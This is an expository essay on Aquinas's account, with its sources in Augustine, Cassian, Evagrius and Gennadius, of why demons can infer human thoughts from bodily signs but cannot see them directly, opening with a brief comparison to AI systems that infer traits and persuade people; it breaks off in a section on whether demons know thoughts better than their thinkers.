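# What demons can know of human minds, and persuasion by AI: Aquinas's limits and the modern comparison

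## What scholastic writers meant by a demon and by a mind

Medieval theologians asked what a demon, as a more powerful intelligence, could learn about a person who did not want to be known, and how far it could influence that person. Thomas Aquinas (about 1225 to 1274), an Italian Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris and Italy, worked out an answer in unusual detail. In his account, a demon cannot see a person's thoughts directly, so it guesses at them from the person's body and conduct. It tempts by stirring up images and feelings, but it cannot move the will itself.

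Artificial intelligence has made the question practical. Companies use software to infer people's traits and opinions from records of what they do, and chatbots can argue with many people individually, adjusting to what each one types. In Public Discourse (2024), a philosophy teacher describes a seminar in which students read Aquinas on angels alongside papers on machine intelligence, because angels let the class ask what a mind is without assuming it must have a body like ours.

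Aquinas's answer depends on his accounts of what a demon is and how the parts of a human mind fit together. The second account matters more, because nearly every limit he puts on demons follows from which parts of the mind have a bodily organ.

### The form of a scholastic article

Scholasticism was the method of teaching and writing in the medieval universities. Scholastic writers drew on the Bible, the early Christian writers and, increasingly in the thirteenth century, Aristotle, and tried to reconcile them by argument. Aquinas's main work, the unfinished *Summa theologiae*, is a long series of questions divided into articles, each of which settles one narrow point. An article starts with objections, introduced by the words "It would seem that", which are arguments for the side Aquinas will usually reject. He then briefly quotes an authority on the other side, gives his own answer, and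 replies to the objections one by one.

A good example is the article, in the question *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, on whether an angel's knowledge is "discursive", meaning that it moves by steps from one known thing to another. One objection is that a higher power can do whatever a lower power can, so angels must be able to reason by syllogism, since humans can. Another is that demons learn by experience, as Isidore of Seville wrote, and that learning by experience means drawing a general truth from many remembered cases. The authority on the other side is Dionysius, a Greek writer of about the year 500 whom medieval readers mistook for a convert of Saint Paul.

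Aquinas sides with Dionysius and holds that angels do not reason step by step about what they know by nature, because they see all the consequences of a principle as soon as they grasp it. Humans, he thinks, have to reason because their intellectual light is feeble. He grants that an angel knows what a syllogism is and sees effects in their causes, but says it never needs a syllogism to reach a new truth. He takes Isidore's word "experience" to apply to demons only by a loose likeness, since they know things in the world as these become present, without reasoning.

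The layout can mislead people who quote Aquinas, because a sentence taken from an objection often states the opposite of what he believed. The replies are worth reading closely. For example, he makes the important remark that angels have no imagination only in passing, in a reply about something else.

### Angels and demons

The Hebrew word translated as "angel" originally meant a messenger, according to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, which credits Augustine (354 to 430) and Dionysius with giving Christian teaching on angels its lasting shape. Plato's demons were morally good, highly intelligent beings who carried prayers to the gods and commands back to mortals.

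For Aquinas, an angel is an intellect and a will without a body. The intellect is the power to understand what things are, and the will is the power to want what the intellect presents as good. The difficulty is explaining how an angel can know anything about the world without eyes or ears.

In *Of The Medium Of The Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas argues that an angel cannot know everything simply by knowing itself, because its nature is limited and only God's nature contains all things. It understands other things through intelligible species, which are the forms in an intellect by which it understands kinds of things. Whoever has the species of a horse, for example, can understand what a horse is. God gives angels these species together with their nature, so they don't have to acquire them from objects over a lifetime, as humans do. Higher angels have fewer species, each covering more. Aquinas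 compares them to people of strong intellect, who grasp many things from a few, while weaker minds need every detail explained.

Aquinas also thinks an angel could not learn as humans do. A mind can get from a material thing to an intelligible species only through an image, which stands halfway between the two, and an angel has no imagination to hold one. As a result, distance makes no difference to what an angel knows, and it goes to a place in order to act there, never to find things out.

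Aquinas denies that an angel thinks of everything it knows at once. In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge* he distinguishes having knowledge from using it. Knowledge that someone has without using it is a habit, the scholastic word for any stable disposition of mind or character, including skills, virtues and vices. A sleeping geometer, for example, still knows geometry. Actual thought is the present use of an intelligible species. An angel always has its natural knowledge but leaves some of it unused. When it thinks through its inborn species, it can think at one time only of what falls under a single species. The distinction between having and using knowledge also applies to human beings, and Aquinas's case for the privacy of thought relies on it.

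Demons are angels who sinned by seeking to be as God, according to the *Summa* (question 63, article 3). An angel's choice is final, so the demons remain as they chose to be.

Demons kept all their natural knowledge, which matters more here than what they lost. Aquinas argues in *The Punishment Of The Demons* that a judge can punish a man by taking away a hand or a foot, but an angel's substance is simple and has no part to remove. Demons do know less of God's secrets than the good angels, and they have lost the kind of knowledge that produces love of God. These losses lead them into particular mistakes. They are never wrong about a thing's natural properties, but on seeing a dead man they may suppose that he will not rise again, because nothing in nature indicates that he will.

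### The powers of a human mind

For Aquinas, the human soul is what makes a body a living human body. He distinguishes its powers by what each one deals with. The table lists them roughly in the order they act when a person sees something, thinks about it and then wants it.

| Power | What it does | Bodily organ? |
|---|---|---|
| Outer senses | Take in colors, sounds and the like from things that are present | Yes: eye, ear and so on |
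| Common sense | Compares what the different senses take in, and makes a person aware of seeing or hearing | Yes |
| Imagination | Keeps images of things after they have gone | Yes |
| Cogitative power | Judges a particular thing to be harmful or useful | Yes: the middle of the head |
| Memory | Keeps those judgments and marks them as past | Yes |
| Intellect | Understands what kinds of things are | No |
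| Sensitive appetite | Desires particular things or recoils from them | Yes: chiefly the heart |
| Will | Wants what the intellect presents as good | No |

The last column comes from *Of Those Things Which Belong To The Powers Of The Soul*, where Aquinas says that understanding and willing take place without a bodily organ, while all the sensitive powers need one. He concludes that, of the soul's powers, only intellect and will can outlast the body.

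Aquinas describes the inner senses in *The Specific Powers of the Soul*. Sight can tell white from black but not white from sweet, so a further power, the common sense, must receive both. (The term here does not mean good judgment.) Receiving an image and keeping it also need different powers, because in bodies, moist things take an impression easily but lose it, while dry things keep an impression well but don't take it easily. The power that keeps images is the imagination, "a sort of treasury of forms", and an image kept there is called a phantasm.

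Then there is the sheep that runs from a wolf. Nothing in the wolf's color or shape is painful to look at, Aquinas points out, and yet the sheep perceives danger. Animals do this by instinct. Humans do it by comparing one case with another, and in them he names the power cogitative, or "particular reason". Avicenna, the Persian philosopher and physician who died in 1037, had added a separate power for combining images, such as gold and a mountain into a golden mountain. Aquinas saw no need for it and gave the job to the imagination, which can therefore show people things they have never seen. (Demons, on his view, make use of this.)

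The intellect draws intelligible species out of phantasms. It learns what a human being is, for example, from images of particular faces and voices. Aquinas holds that in this life people still need a phantasm every time they think, even about something they learned long ago. His evidence is that people who try to understand a thing notice that they picture examples of it, and that an injury to the organ of imagination can stop someone from using knowledge they already have.

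A modern reader will probably take that second fact as evidence that the intellect is in the brain as well. Aquinas thinks the injury takes away the images, which leaves the intellect with nothing to work on. Evidence from injuries alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations. Aquinas denies that the intellect has an organ mostly because it can consider anything that exists, while the senses reach only bodies. This argument is open to question, and a reader who rejects it will also have to reject much of what Aquinas concludes about demons.

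Wanting divides in the same way. The sensitive appetite pursues or avoids particular things, such as this meal or that dog, whereas the will aims at the good in general. In *Of The Subject Of The Soul's Passions*, Aquinas makes bodily change part of the definition of a passion, which is a movement of the sensitive appetite. Anger is partly a heating of the blood around the heart, and without some such change there would be no passion of anger, whereas the tiredness an eye may feel from staring is no part of seeing. The will has no organ and no passions in this strict sense, but some of its acts resemble them, which is how Aquinas can say that God and the angels love. He likewise allows demons sorrow only as the will's resistance to how things are.

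### Spirits and humors

Scholastic writers described the body's role in terms of "spirits and humors", the medieval physiology of the nerves and the blood. The spirits are a fine, hot, airy substance inside the body, not angels or ghosts. The humors are the body's four fluids: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile.

Nadav explains in *The Mediating Spirit in Salernitan Reflections on the Body-Soul Nexus* that physicians in twelfth-century Salerno, then the main center of medical learning in Latin Europe, described three spirits: a natural spirit from the liver, a vital spirit from the heart and an animal spirit from the brain. ("Animal" comes from *anima*, soul.) Veins, arteries and nerves spread these spirits through the body. Albertus Magnus, who taught Aquinas, held that the arteries carry heat and vital spirit out from the left side of the heart, while the veins deliver the humors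 as nourishment.

The fullest account of how spirit was thought to behave comes from a little after Aquinas's death. Mansfeld and Gensler (2022), in *Walter Burley on the Spiritus in the Parva Naturalia Commentaries*, reconstruct the views of Burley, an Oxford master who lectured on Aristotle between about 1301 and 1306. Burley held that the heart makes spirit from digested food and the nerves carry it. The body has a limited supply, so when the stomach needs a large share after a meal, less reaches the brain and limbs, and the person feels drowsy. Burley also thought that each person is born with a particular proportion of heat and moisture, which determines whether their temperament is sanguine, choleric, phlegmatic or melancholic. Mansfeld and Gensler add that the Latin scholars could no longer distinguish Aristotle's own idea of spirit from what his Greek and Arabic successors had added.

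Aquinas gives the brain a smaller role in thought than the physicians do. The *Pantegni*, a medical encyclopedia that the Salernitans read in translation from Arabic, attributes imagination, reason and memory to the purest spirit in the brain, although it adds that this spirit is probably only the soul's instrument. Aquinas agrees with the physicians that "particular reason" is located in the middle of the head, but holds that reason proper has no organ. If he had placed reason proper there too, he would have found it much harder to argue that thoughts are hidden from demons, since he believed that demons know bodies so well.

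### An old rival

Suppose a woman sees a man who was once her rival. Her eyes take in his color and shape, and the common sense combines the sight of his face with the sound of his voice. Her imagination holds a phantasm of the same face, some years younger. With it she remembers an insult as past and harmful, and her cogitative power judges that she should be wary of this particular man. So far, everything has happened in bodily organs.

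Her intellect now understands the old remark as an injustice. She has known for years what injustice is, and kept that knowledge as a habit while thinking about other things. She is now using it, so it has become an actual thought, accompanied by a phantasm of the scene.

She grows angry. In *Of The Effects Of Anger* Aquinas traces anger to the memory of a wrong, which brings sorrow and a desire for revenge that is partly pleasant to dwell on. Anger normally fades with the memory, but meeting the man again has presumably revived both. Her blood and vital spirits heat up around the heart, and the disturbance spreads to her eyes, face and tongue, which show feeling most plainly. Aquinas borrows a list of symptoms from Pope Gregory the Great that includes a quick heartbeat, trembling and stammering. He likens the heat of anger to that of bile, and the gentler heat of love to that of blood, which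 is why he thinks sanguine people are more inclined to love.

The anger also interferes with her reasoning, though only indirectly. Reason has no bodily organ for hot blood to disturb, but it needs the imagination and the other sensitive powers, and bodily agitation upsets those, much as drink does. Aquinas considers anger the passion that most obviously obstructs judgment.

Whether to speak is still up to her will. A settled habit of patience would make silence easier, but the decision would still be hers. Aquinas notes that an angry person may fall silent because reason restrains the tongue even though it has not calmed the wish for revenge, or because the heart is so disturbed that the tongue cannot move. In either case, someone watching from across the room would see the same flushed face, hear nothing, and have to guess whether she had decided to keep quiet.

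## How Augustine and the monks thought demons learn thoughts (about 380 to 1250)

Long before Aquinas, Christian writers held that a demon watching that silent, red-faced woman would also have to guess what she was thinking. They took this view from the Bible. In Jeremiah 17:9-10, the prophet calls the human heart unsearchable and asks who can know it, and God replies that he searches it. "Heart" in the Bible usually covers thought and intention as well as feeling. In 1 Corinthians 2:11, Paul asks who knows what is in a person except that person's own spirit. Aquinas quotes both passages in *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, where he argues that God alone sees a thought as it is in the mind.

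Neither verse mentions demons. Paul is only using a comparison to explain why nobody but God's own Spirit knows what is in God. If the verses ruled out all knowledge of other people's thoughts, they would be false, since old friends often know what the other is thinking. Some passages even seem to imply that demons can see into people's hearts. In John 13:2 the devil puts the plan to betray Jesus into Judas's heart, and it is hard to see how he could do that without being able to look into it.

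### Monks under observation

The earliest detailed answers came from Christian monks in the Egyptian desert, where many had moved during the fourth century to live as hermits or in small communities. They believed that demons watched them all day, and they understood temptation as a fight with particular demons. Evagrius of Pontus (about 345 to 399), who spent his last years among them, described the demons' methods in the *Praktikos*, a hundred short chapters of advice.

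Evagrius sorts temptations into eight "thoughts": gluttony, lust, love of money, sadness, anger, a restless boredom called acedia, vainglory and pride. A thought, in his sense, is a suggestion that turns up in the mind, usually with a picture or a little story. In the thought of gluttony, for example, a fasting monk pictures his liver ruined and no doctor nearby. A monk can't help being disturbed by these thoughts, but he can refuse to let them stay. So a demon that has made a suggestion still has to find out whether the monk has taken it up. Evagrius writes that it finds out from some word the monk says or some movement of his body. Only God, who made the mind, knows it directly and "does not need symptoms".

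Demons also watch monks over longer periods. When they are losing, they withdraw for a while, see which virtue the monk is neglecting, and attack there. Evagrius tells monks to study the demons in return, by noting when each thought grows or fades and which thoughts tend to follow which. He isn't perfectly consistent about what demons can see. His chapter on sadness describes tempting thoughts that notice the soul following them without resistance, and mentions no bodily sign, though this may just be loose wording.

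John Cassian (about 360 to 435) lived among the Egyptian monks as a young man and later founded a monastery at Marseille. His books, which explained Evagrius's eight thoughts at length, greatly influenced monastic life in the West, according to the Gifford Archives. *Conference 7* is a conversation in which his friend Germanus questions an Egyptian abbot named Serenus.

Germanus raises the difficulty about Judas. He says that most of our bad thoughts come from demons, so it is absurd to suppose that demons can't see them. Serenus replies that only God can enter a soul, because only God has no body at all. Angels, demons and human souls all have some kind of very fine body, and no such being can get inside another. So even when a demon has suggested a thought, it has to learn from outside whether the person has accepted it.

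In one of Cassian's examples, a demon suggests food to a monk. If the monk then glances anxiously at the window or the sun, or asks what time it is, the demon knows that greed has got in. If the suggestion was lust, the demon looks for signs of arousal, or for the absence of the groan a monk ought to give at such an idea. It recognizes anger and grief by panting, silent groaning or a change of color. The demon thus learns which vice a man is prone to and keeps tempting him with it. Serenus doesn't find this mysterious, because clever men can also judge a person's state of mind from his face and bearing, and demons are cleverer than men.

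He then compares demons to burglars in a dark house who can't see where the valuables are. The burglars scatter fine sand and identify each metal by the sound the grains make when they hit it. Demons likewise try suggestions on a monk and watch for a bodily reaction. This is a better method than simple face-reading because the demon doesn't have to wait for the monk to show what he is thinking. It can keep trying suggestions until he reacts to one.

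Serenus says that the thieves reach "certain knowledge", which seems too strong. Evagrius also describes a monk who keeps looking out of his window to check how far the sun is from the ninth hour, about three in the afternoon. Evagrius takes this as a sign of acedia, the boredom that makes a monk want to leave his cell. The demons in Cassian's dialogue would conclude that he was hungry. Monks commonly ate at the ninth hour, so both readings are sensible, and the demons couldn't tell from the glance alone which was right.

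In the same dialogue, Serenus argues that demons can incite people but not force them, since otherwise nobody could ever resist. Germanus objects that possessed people say and do things against their will. Serenus answers that the demon has weighed down the parts of the body that the mind depends on, as wine or a fever can, still without entering the soul. Aquinas explains in much the same way how anger clouds judgment.

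### Augustine and the oracle of Serapis

Augustine took up the subject because of a prophecy. In 391 or 392, the great temple of the god Serapis in Alexandria was destroyed after riots, and pagans said that an oracle had foretold it. Some years later, during Holy Week, a group of Christian laymen asked Augustine how a demon could have known. He recorded the conversation, with a fuller reply, in *On the Divination of Demons*, written sometime between about 406 and 410.

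Augustine replies that demons know a good deal, all of it by natural means. Their bodies are made of air, which gives them sharper senses and far greater speed than ours, and their long lives have given them much more experience. He argues that none of this makes them worth worshipping, since a hunting dog finds the hidden animal before the hunter does without being wiser than the hunter. Doctors, sailors and farmers also make predictions that look like magic to people who know nothing of their trades. As for Serapis, the Hebrew prophets had announced the end of the pagan gods centuries earlier, and the demon could have repeated their prophecy once it saw the end coming.

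Augustine then says that demons sometimes learn people's intentions "with complete ease", even unspoken ones, from signs that the mind produces in the body. This also explains some of their predictions, since a demon that announces what a man will do next week may be reporting what the man has already decided.

Augustine argues that because strong emotion shows on the face, where other people can see it, it should not be incredible that calmer thoughts also produce signs, too faint for human senses but not for a demon's. This is a guess, since it assumes that even a quiet thought, such as adding up a bill, leaves some trace in the body, and Augustine gives no example of such a trace. It is also a good deal weaker than his statement a few lines earlier about what demons do with complete ease, because he now says only that we ought not to find the idea unbelievable.

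O'Neill (2011), in *‘You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive’*, compares these demons to Sherlock Holmes, who astonishes Dr. Watson with that remark, then explains that he inferred it from Watson's tan and stiff left arm. On O'Neill's reading, demonic knowledge differs from human knowledge only in degree, and a demon reads a mind as a good poker player does. Augustine thought that demons, with their thin bodies, could enter human ones unnoticed and mix imaginary sights into people's thoughts. O'Neill notes that Augustine also wondered whether a demon inside a body could observe the imprints that thoughts leave there.

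Augustine says demons make mistakes because they rely on natural signs. A doctor may correctly see that a patient is recovering, and the patient may then die of something else. Similarly, angels acting for God may upset a demon's forecast without warning. Demons also lie for pleasure, he says, and when a prophecy fails they arrange for the human interpreters to take the blame. He thinks they can be more confident about people they know well, and are certain that some will give in to temptation because they have seen how those people habitually behave.

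### What Augustine took back

In the last book of *The Literal Meaning of Genesis*, which he finished around 415, Augustine returned to the question of how demons come to know the images in a human mind. He found the means hard to discover, but regarded it as established that demons had reported people's thoughts. He also argued that demons cannot see a person's inner virtue, because if the devil had been able to see Job's patience, he would not have tested it and lost.

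Augustine then describes cases that are only loosely relevant. In one, a man in a frenzy spoke of a healthy woman's funeral as if he had already watched it, and described the route of the procession. She died suddenly a few days later, and the procession took that route. If Augustine has the facts right, this was a remarkable coincidence or prediction, but it didn't involve knowing anyone's thoughts, and he doesn't say that a demon was involved.

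Augustine did know of a better case. In *Against the Academics*, a dialogue he wrote in 386, one of the speakers recalls a diviner at Carthage named Albicerius. A man asked Albicerius to read his mind. Albicerius replied that the man was thinking of a line of Virgil and recited it, although he had hardly any schooling. Augustine probably had stories like this in mind when he called the matter established. They are secondhand, and a skilled entertainer might be able to do the same.

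In the *Retractations*, a review of his own books written in about 426 and 427, Augustine says that he wrote the sentence about bodily signs in *On the Divination of Demons* with more confidence than he should have on a very obscure subject.

Augustine still holds that demons learn people's thoughts, and repeats that experience has shown it, but he is no longer confident about how they do it. People's bodies may give off signs as they think that demons can perceive and humans can't, as he had claimed earlier, or demons may use some other, spiritual power. He says that humans can find out which is true only with great difficulty, or not at all.

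Augustine's qualification of his earlier position seems bigger than O'Neill's phrase "a little" suggests. While demons depended on bodily signs, they could not learn of a thought that left no mark on the body. A spiritual power of unknown reach has no such limit, and it might amount to seeing thoughts directly. *Demonic Phenomena*, a study of the demons in Augustine's writings, concludes that they have power only over bodies and appearances and know even these from the outside. That fits the earlier book well, but the *Retractations* leave open something more.

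When Aquinas cites the passage in *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, he reports Augustine's remark that nobody can say how demons learn thoughts, but leaves out the mention of a spiritual power.

### Gennadius, Bede and John of Damascus

Medieval readers had another reason to overlook Augustine's doubt, because a book that circulated for centuries under his name appeared to settle the question. Gennadius, a priest at Marseille, wrote the *Book of Church Dogmas*, a short list of Christian doctrines, late in the fifth century. He writes that we are certain the devil does not see the soul's inner thoughts, that experience has taught us the devil gathers them from movements of the body and signs of feeling, and that God alone knows the secrets of the heart.

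Cassian had taught roughly the same thing in the same city two generations earlier, and Gennadius probably got it from him. The passage, attributed to Augustine, ruled out the spiritual power that Augustine himself had left open. A theologian who trusted the attribution would have thought that Augustine first asserted that demons read bodily signs, then doubted it, and then apparently became certain of it again.

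Both men appeal to experience, but cases where demons report thoughts correctly can't show how they learned them. Albicerius would have given the same answer whether his demon saw the line of Virgil in the man's mind or picked it up from a movement of the man's lips. Failures are better evidence, because demons who could see everything in a mind would not need to back off and watch for a neglected virtue, as Evagrius says they do, and the devil would not have tested Job. This evidence will persuade only someone who already accepts the stories.

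Later writing also bears on the difficulty about Judas. Bede, the English monk and historian who died in 735, commented on Jesus's statement in Mark's Gospel that evil thoughts come out of the human heart. He followed Jerome in concluding that the devil can encourage and inflame evil thoughts but is not their author. Later theologians shortened this to the formula that the devil kindles evil thoughts and does not send them. John of Damascus, a Greek-speaking monk who died around 750, seemed to disagree. He wrote that demons had devised every vice and impure passion, and that God allows them to assail people with these, although they cannot force anyone.

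Bede and John were closer than the formula suggests, since both left the decision to the person under attack, but their difference affects what a demon can know. If Bede is right, the thought is the person's own from the start, and Germanus has no reason to think that a demon must be able to see it. If John is right, demons know which thoughts they have sent, and the theologian needs Cassian's reply that they still have to find out whether anyone has accepted them. Gennadius at least partly agrees with Bede, because he says that some evil thoughts arise from our own free choice without the devil's help.

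### Peter Lombard's textbook

Peter Lombard, a teacher at the cathedral school in Paris and later the city's bishop, included several of these texts in his textbook, the *Sentences*, in the 1150s. Otherwise they might have stayed scattered across monastic libraries. The book's four parts arrange quotations from the Bible and early Christian writers by subject, with Lombard's attempts to reconcile them. In the 1220s the Paris master Alexander of Hales began to base his lectures on it. Before long, anyone who wanted to become a master of theology in Paris had to lecture on it, and Aquinas did so in the 1250s.

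Lombard discusses demons in the second book, in the sections that editors number as distinctions 7 and 8. In distinction 7 he repeats a list from Isidore of Seville, who says demons know things through their subtle nature, their long experience and what higher spirits reveal to them. The last chapter heading of that distinction, as the Franciscan Archive gives it, concerns things that evil angels could do by their natural strength but cannot do because God forbids it. The difference between lacking an ability and being forbidden to use it matters for thoughts, because a demon that had no way of seeing them would be very different from one that could see them but lacked permission.

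In Distinction 8, Lombard considers whether all angels have bodies and how demons can "enter" people. He quotes Gennadius, who says that a demon can press upon a soul but only the soul's creator can enter it. He also quotes Bede on Ananias, whose heart Satan "filled" according to Acts. Bede says Satan did this by luring Ananias into malice, without entering him.

Lectures on these few pages could range widely. *An Unknown Demonologist at the University of Paris* examines how the Dominican Hugh of Saint-Cher interpreted the two distinctions in about 1231 to 1234. Hugh looked for rational explanations of how demons could heal, speak, take on bodies and even father children, and illustrated Lombard's text with stories about figures such as Simon Magus, the magician in Acts. Bonaventure, a Franciscan lecturing in Paris around 1250, used distinction 8 to ask whether demons can see our thoughts.

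By then most Paris theologians had stopped believing that demons have bodies, which weakened the older explanations. Augustine had said that demons notice faint signs because their bodies of air give them sharp senses, but a demon without a body has no senses. Cassian had argued that demons cannot enter the soul because, unlike God, they have bodies, but demons without bodies would not differ from God in this way.

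Augustine never took back his claim that demons had reported people's thoughts, yet according to Scripture, only God knows the heart. Bonaventure and Aquinas still had to accept both. Gennadius's explanation, that demons infer thoughts from the body, fit both claims. But he did not explain why a pure intellect, with nothing physical in its way, could not see a thought directly.

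## Aquinas on why demons cannot see thoughts directly (1256 to 1272)

Aquinas tried to supply the missing explanation at least three times. He first did so in *On Truth* (*De veritate*), a set of questions he debated in Paris between 1256 and 1259. He tried again in the *Summa* in the later 1260s, and in *On Evil*, another set of debated questions, in about 1270 to 1272. He reached the same conclusion each time, but his reasons changed, and some are better than others.

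In the first two works, Aquinas asks what angels can see and mentions demons only in passing. But demons kept the natural powers of angels, so if an angel can't naturally see a thought, neither can a demon.

Aquinas accepted that demons learn many thoughts from bodily signs, but he denied that they see a thought in itself. In the Latin text of *De malo* (*On Evil*), he explains that seeing a thought in itself means knowing it as a man knows his own thoughts. He also discusses Augustine's doubt more openly there than in the *Summa*. He quotes the whole sentence from the *Retractations*, including the suggestion that demons may have some spiritual power of knowing thoughts, and offers his own argument as a way of looking into the difficulty.

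### Free acts and natural likenesses

In *On Truth*, Aquinas argues that before someone can think of something, the will has to turn the intellect to a species it already has. The woman who met her old rival can think of injustice only if her will does this, so a demon could not see her thought without seeing her will move.

Aquinas says that an angel cannot see a person's thoughts directly, because the species God gave the angels are likenesses of things in nature, such as horses. No natural cause moves the will, since only God can act on it, so Aquinas concludes that none of these species is a likeness of a movement of the will. An angel can learn of such a movement only if God reveals it. Aquinas applies this even to an angel that has helped someone understand a subject, which knows what the person is now able to think about but not whether he is thinking about it.

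As Casey (1989) points out in *Angelic Interiority*, the argument is valid. It is harder to say whether its premises are true. Suppose the rival freely decides to leave the room. No natural cause settled this in advance, but on Aquinas's view a demon would still see him leave, because demons recognize events once they are happening. The freedom of the decision explains why the demon couldn't have been sure of it yesterday, but not why the demon can't see the decision now that the man has made it.

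Aquinas therefore also needs to claim that an angel's species can represent walking but not willing. He makes this claim and repeats it in *On Evil*, where he writes that the species God gave the angels are for knowing lower natures and don't extend to voluntary thoughts. He gives very little argument for it in either place.

### What is subject to God alone

In the *Summa*, Aquinas argues more briefly and doesn't mention likenesses. In the article on secret thoughts, available in English from the online library CCEL, he says that a rational creature is subject only to God, who is its final goal and who alone can act inside it. He concludes that only God knows what is in the will and what depends on the will alone. Actual thinking depends on the will alone, he says, because people who have a species use it when they like.

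Even if only God can move the will, it doesn't obviously follow that only God can see it move. Neighbors can see a front door open, though only the owner can unlock it. Aquinas seems to need a rule that connects the ability to cause something with the ability to know it, and he states one in *On Evil*.

### Species and use

Aquinas, in *On Evil*, distinguishes two things in every thought: the species and the person's use of it. He says that the two are the same only in God. A demon can see the species in a human intellect but can't see how the person is using them. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

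1. An actual thought involves an intelligible species and a use of that species.
2. A higher intellect can know the species in a lower one, so a demon can know the species in a human intellect.
3. A person uses a species by willing to use it.
4. The will aims at the good in general, and the source of all good is God, so only God can move the will from within.
5. When the highest cause moves something directly, only that cause and the thing it moves can know of the movement.
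6. Therefore only God and the person can know how the person's will is moving.
7. Therefore only God and the person can know, other than by signs, what the person is actually thinking.

In the second step, Aquinas holds that a higher mind, with its broader species, can fully understand and judge the narrower species of a lower mind, but not the reverse. A demon could therefore survey everything the woman has ever learned. It would know that she understands what injustice is and which languages she reads, but not whether she is thinking about any of this at the moment.

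In one of his replies, Aquinas makes the point more general by saying that demons can know a person's habits better than their thoughts, because a habit is there whether or not the will is using it. This fits badly with Augustine's argument that the devil couldn't see Job's patience, since patience is a habit. Aquinas could answer that Job's patience came from grace, which is beyond a demon's natural knowledge. He doesn't mention Job in this article, so it is hard to know whether he noticed the problem.

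### The citizen, the official and the king

Aquinas supports the fifth step with a comparison. A citizen is under an official (*praepositus*, someone set over others), and the official is under a king. If the king gives the citizen an order directly, the official can't know what it was. Only the king and the citizen who acts on it know. The king stands for God, the official for the demon, and the order for the movement of the citizen's will.

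The comparison explains one kind of ignorance quite well. An official normally learns of the king's orders because they pass through his office, but this order did not. Similarly, a demon can learn much of what happens in a person by tracing lower causes such as food, heat and the movement of the humors, but on Aquinas's view a free act of will has no such causes.

But an official can find things out in other ways, such as by reading the king's letter over the citizen's shoulder. His place in the chain of command means only that nobody has to tell him. Aquinas has also allowed that demons know some things they had no part in causing. Humans get their intelligible species from phantasms without help from demons, and demons can still see those species. So he needs to explain why a demon must be part of the chain of causes to know how someone uses a species, but not to know the species itself.

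In *On Truth*, Aquinas argues that demons have no likeness of an act of will by which to recognize it. If this is added to the comparison with the king and the official, the official can't read the letter even if he gets hold of it. It is a little surprising that Aquinas doesn't repeat the point in his main answer in *On Evil*, since the comparison doesn't prove enough without it.

### One image, many thoughts

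Aquinas's own theory of the mind is open to a good objection. If every human thought needs a phantasm, and phantasms are in a bodily organ, it seems a demon could find out what someone is thinking by looking at that organ.

Some people had apparently held that demons can read thoughts that use images but not thoughts of pure contemplation. An objector in *On Evil* replies that there are no thoughts of the second kind, since Aristotle says that the soul never understands without a phantasm, or mental image. According to Dionysius, even what God reveals comes to people under images.

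Aquinas agrees with the objector that people need images even to think about God because, he says, they know God through things God has made. He adds only that images don't cause all human knowledge, since revelation causes some of it. This reply is weak because the objector had argued that demons could see the images people use, and that argument hardly depends on where the knowledge came from.

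Aquinas gives the better answer in his earlier works. In *On Truth* he says that reason can direct its thought to different objects using the same phantasms, so someone who knew all the phantasms still wouldn't know the thoughts. In the *Summa* article he says that the intellect can use what is in the imagination in various ways. The woman who pictures her rival's face may be thinking that he wronged her, that he has aged badly, or that she ought to forgive him. A demon who saw the picture perfectly couldn't tell which. Aquinas makes the same point about species in *On Truth*, saying that people can think many different things about human beings using the one species they have of a human being.

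This is a good reply, but it may leave little hidden from demons. People have long series of images, which would often narrow down what they were thinking. Many people also think in words. If the woman silently says to herself that she will forgive him, she presumably has images of the sounds, and these would be in the same bodily organ as the picture of his face. Aquinas could rightly say that she might be rehearsing the words without meaning them, but the demon would still know what she was thinking about and would be missing only her attitude to it. The reply shows that images don't settle what a thought is, but it doesn't show that demons usually can't work it out.

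Aquinas also tries to limit what demons can see in the imagination. In the *Summa* he says that angels can know what is happening in an animal's imagination and appetite, because these follow bodily causes and the animal has no control over them. Angels can know the same about a human being to the extent that human appetite also follows the body. But they don't necessarily know the images and passions that a person's will and reason have produced.

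This is hard to reconcile with his view that the imagination has an organ. If the woman calls up her rival's face on purpose, the image is in the same organ as it would be if it had come to her unprompted. Perhaps Aquinas means that angels work out what someone is imagining from the state of the body that causes it, and can't do this when the will is the cause. It still isn't clear why they couldn't look at the image itself. In the last sentence of the same reply he argues as if they could, and relies instead on the point that the intellect can use an image in different ways.

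### How a will can hide a thought

Another objection in *On Evil* is that the will seems to have no way to hide anything from a demon. There seem to be three ways to hide a thing: getting rid of it, moving it far away or putting something in front of it. On this argument, the first fails because a person who got rid of a thought would no longer be thinking it. The second fails because distance makes no difference to an angel. The third fails because a demon can see everything else in the soul, so nothing there could screen the thought.

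Aquinas replies that thoughts are hidden simply because they come from the will, not because the will hides them in any of these ways. On this account, the woman doesn't have to guard her thoughts against demons, and she couldn't expose them by being careless.

He had put it differently in the *Summa*, where he wrote that the will "shuts up its secrets", which makes concealment sound like something people do. He gave two reasons there why one person can't see another's thoughts: the thickness of the body and the will. He wrote that the resurrection would remove the first obstacle, which angels have never had, but that the second would remain.

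A later question of the *Summa*, *The Speech of the Angels*, helps to reconcile the two statements. Aquinas says there that an intellect can hold a thought in store, consider it, or direct it to something else, such as an action or another mind. The will moves the thought from each of these states to the next. One angel speaks to another, without voice or gesture, by willing that the other know its thought. So a thought stays private unless the thinker chooses to direct it to another mind. When Aquinas says that the will shuts up its secrets, he may only mean that it hasn't directed them to anyone else.

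There is still some tension between the two accounts. An angel's decision to share a thought comes from its will, as the thought does. If everything that comes from the will were hidden for that reason alone, the decision would be hidden too, and the other angel would hear nothing. Aquinas must think that the will can reveal what it has hidden, so privacy is partly a matter of control. His reply in *On Evil* leaves this out.

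Aquinas says that people need words or other signs to share a thought, even when they want others to know it, because the body is in the way. But part of that difficulty is that the listener depends on the senses, and angels don't. On his account of angelic speech, then, it seems that a person could tell an angel something just by wanting the angel to know it. If so, a person could presumably tell a demon something in the same way. Aquinas doesn't consider this possibility in any of his three articles on secret thoughts.

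Aquinas explains why a superior mind can be unaware of what an inferior one is thinking. Higher angels teach lower ones about God and the world, never the reverse. But each angel is "first and supreme" with respect to its own will, so even the lowest has something to tell the highest. Aquinas adds that only learning the truth about things makes an intellect more perfect. Learning what someone else wants or is thinking does not, so an angel that can't see others' thoughts isn't missing anything it ought to have.

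### Knowing what thinking is

According to another objection in *On Evil*, demons must know our thoughts better than we do, because thoughts are in the soul and demons know human souls better than humans do.

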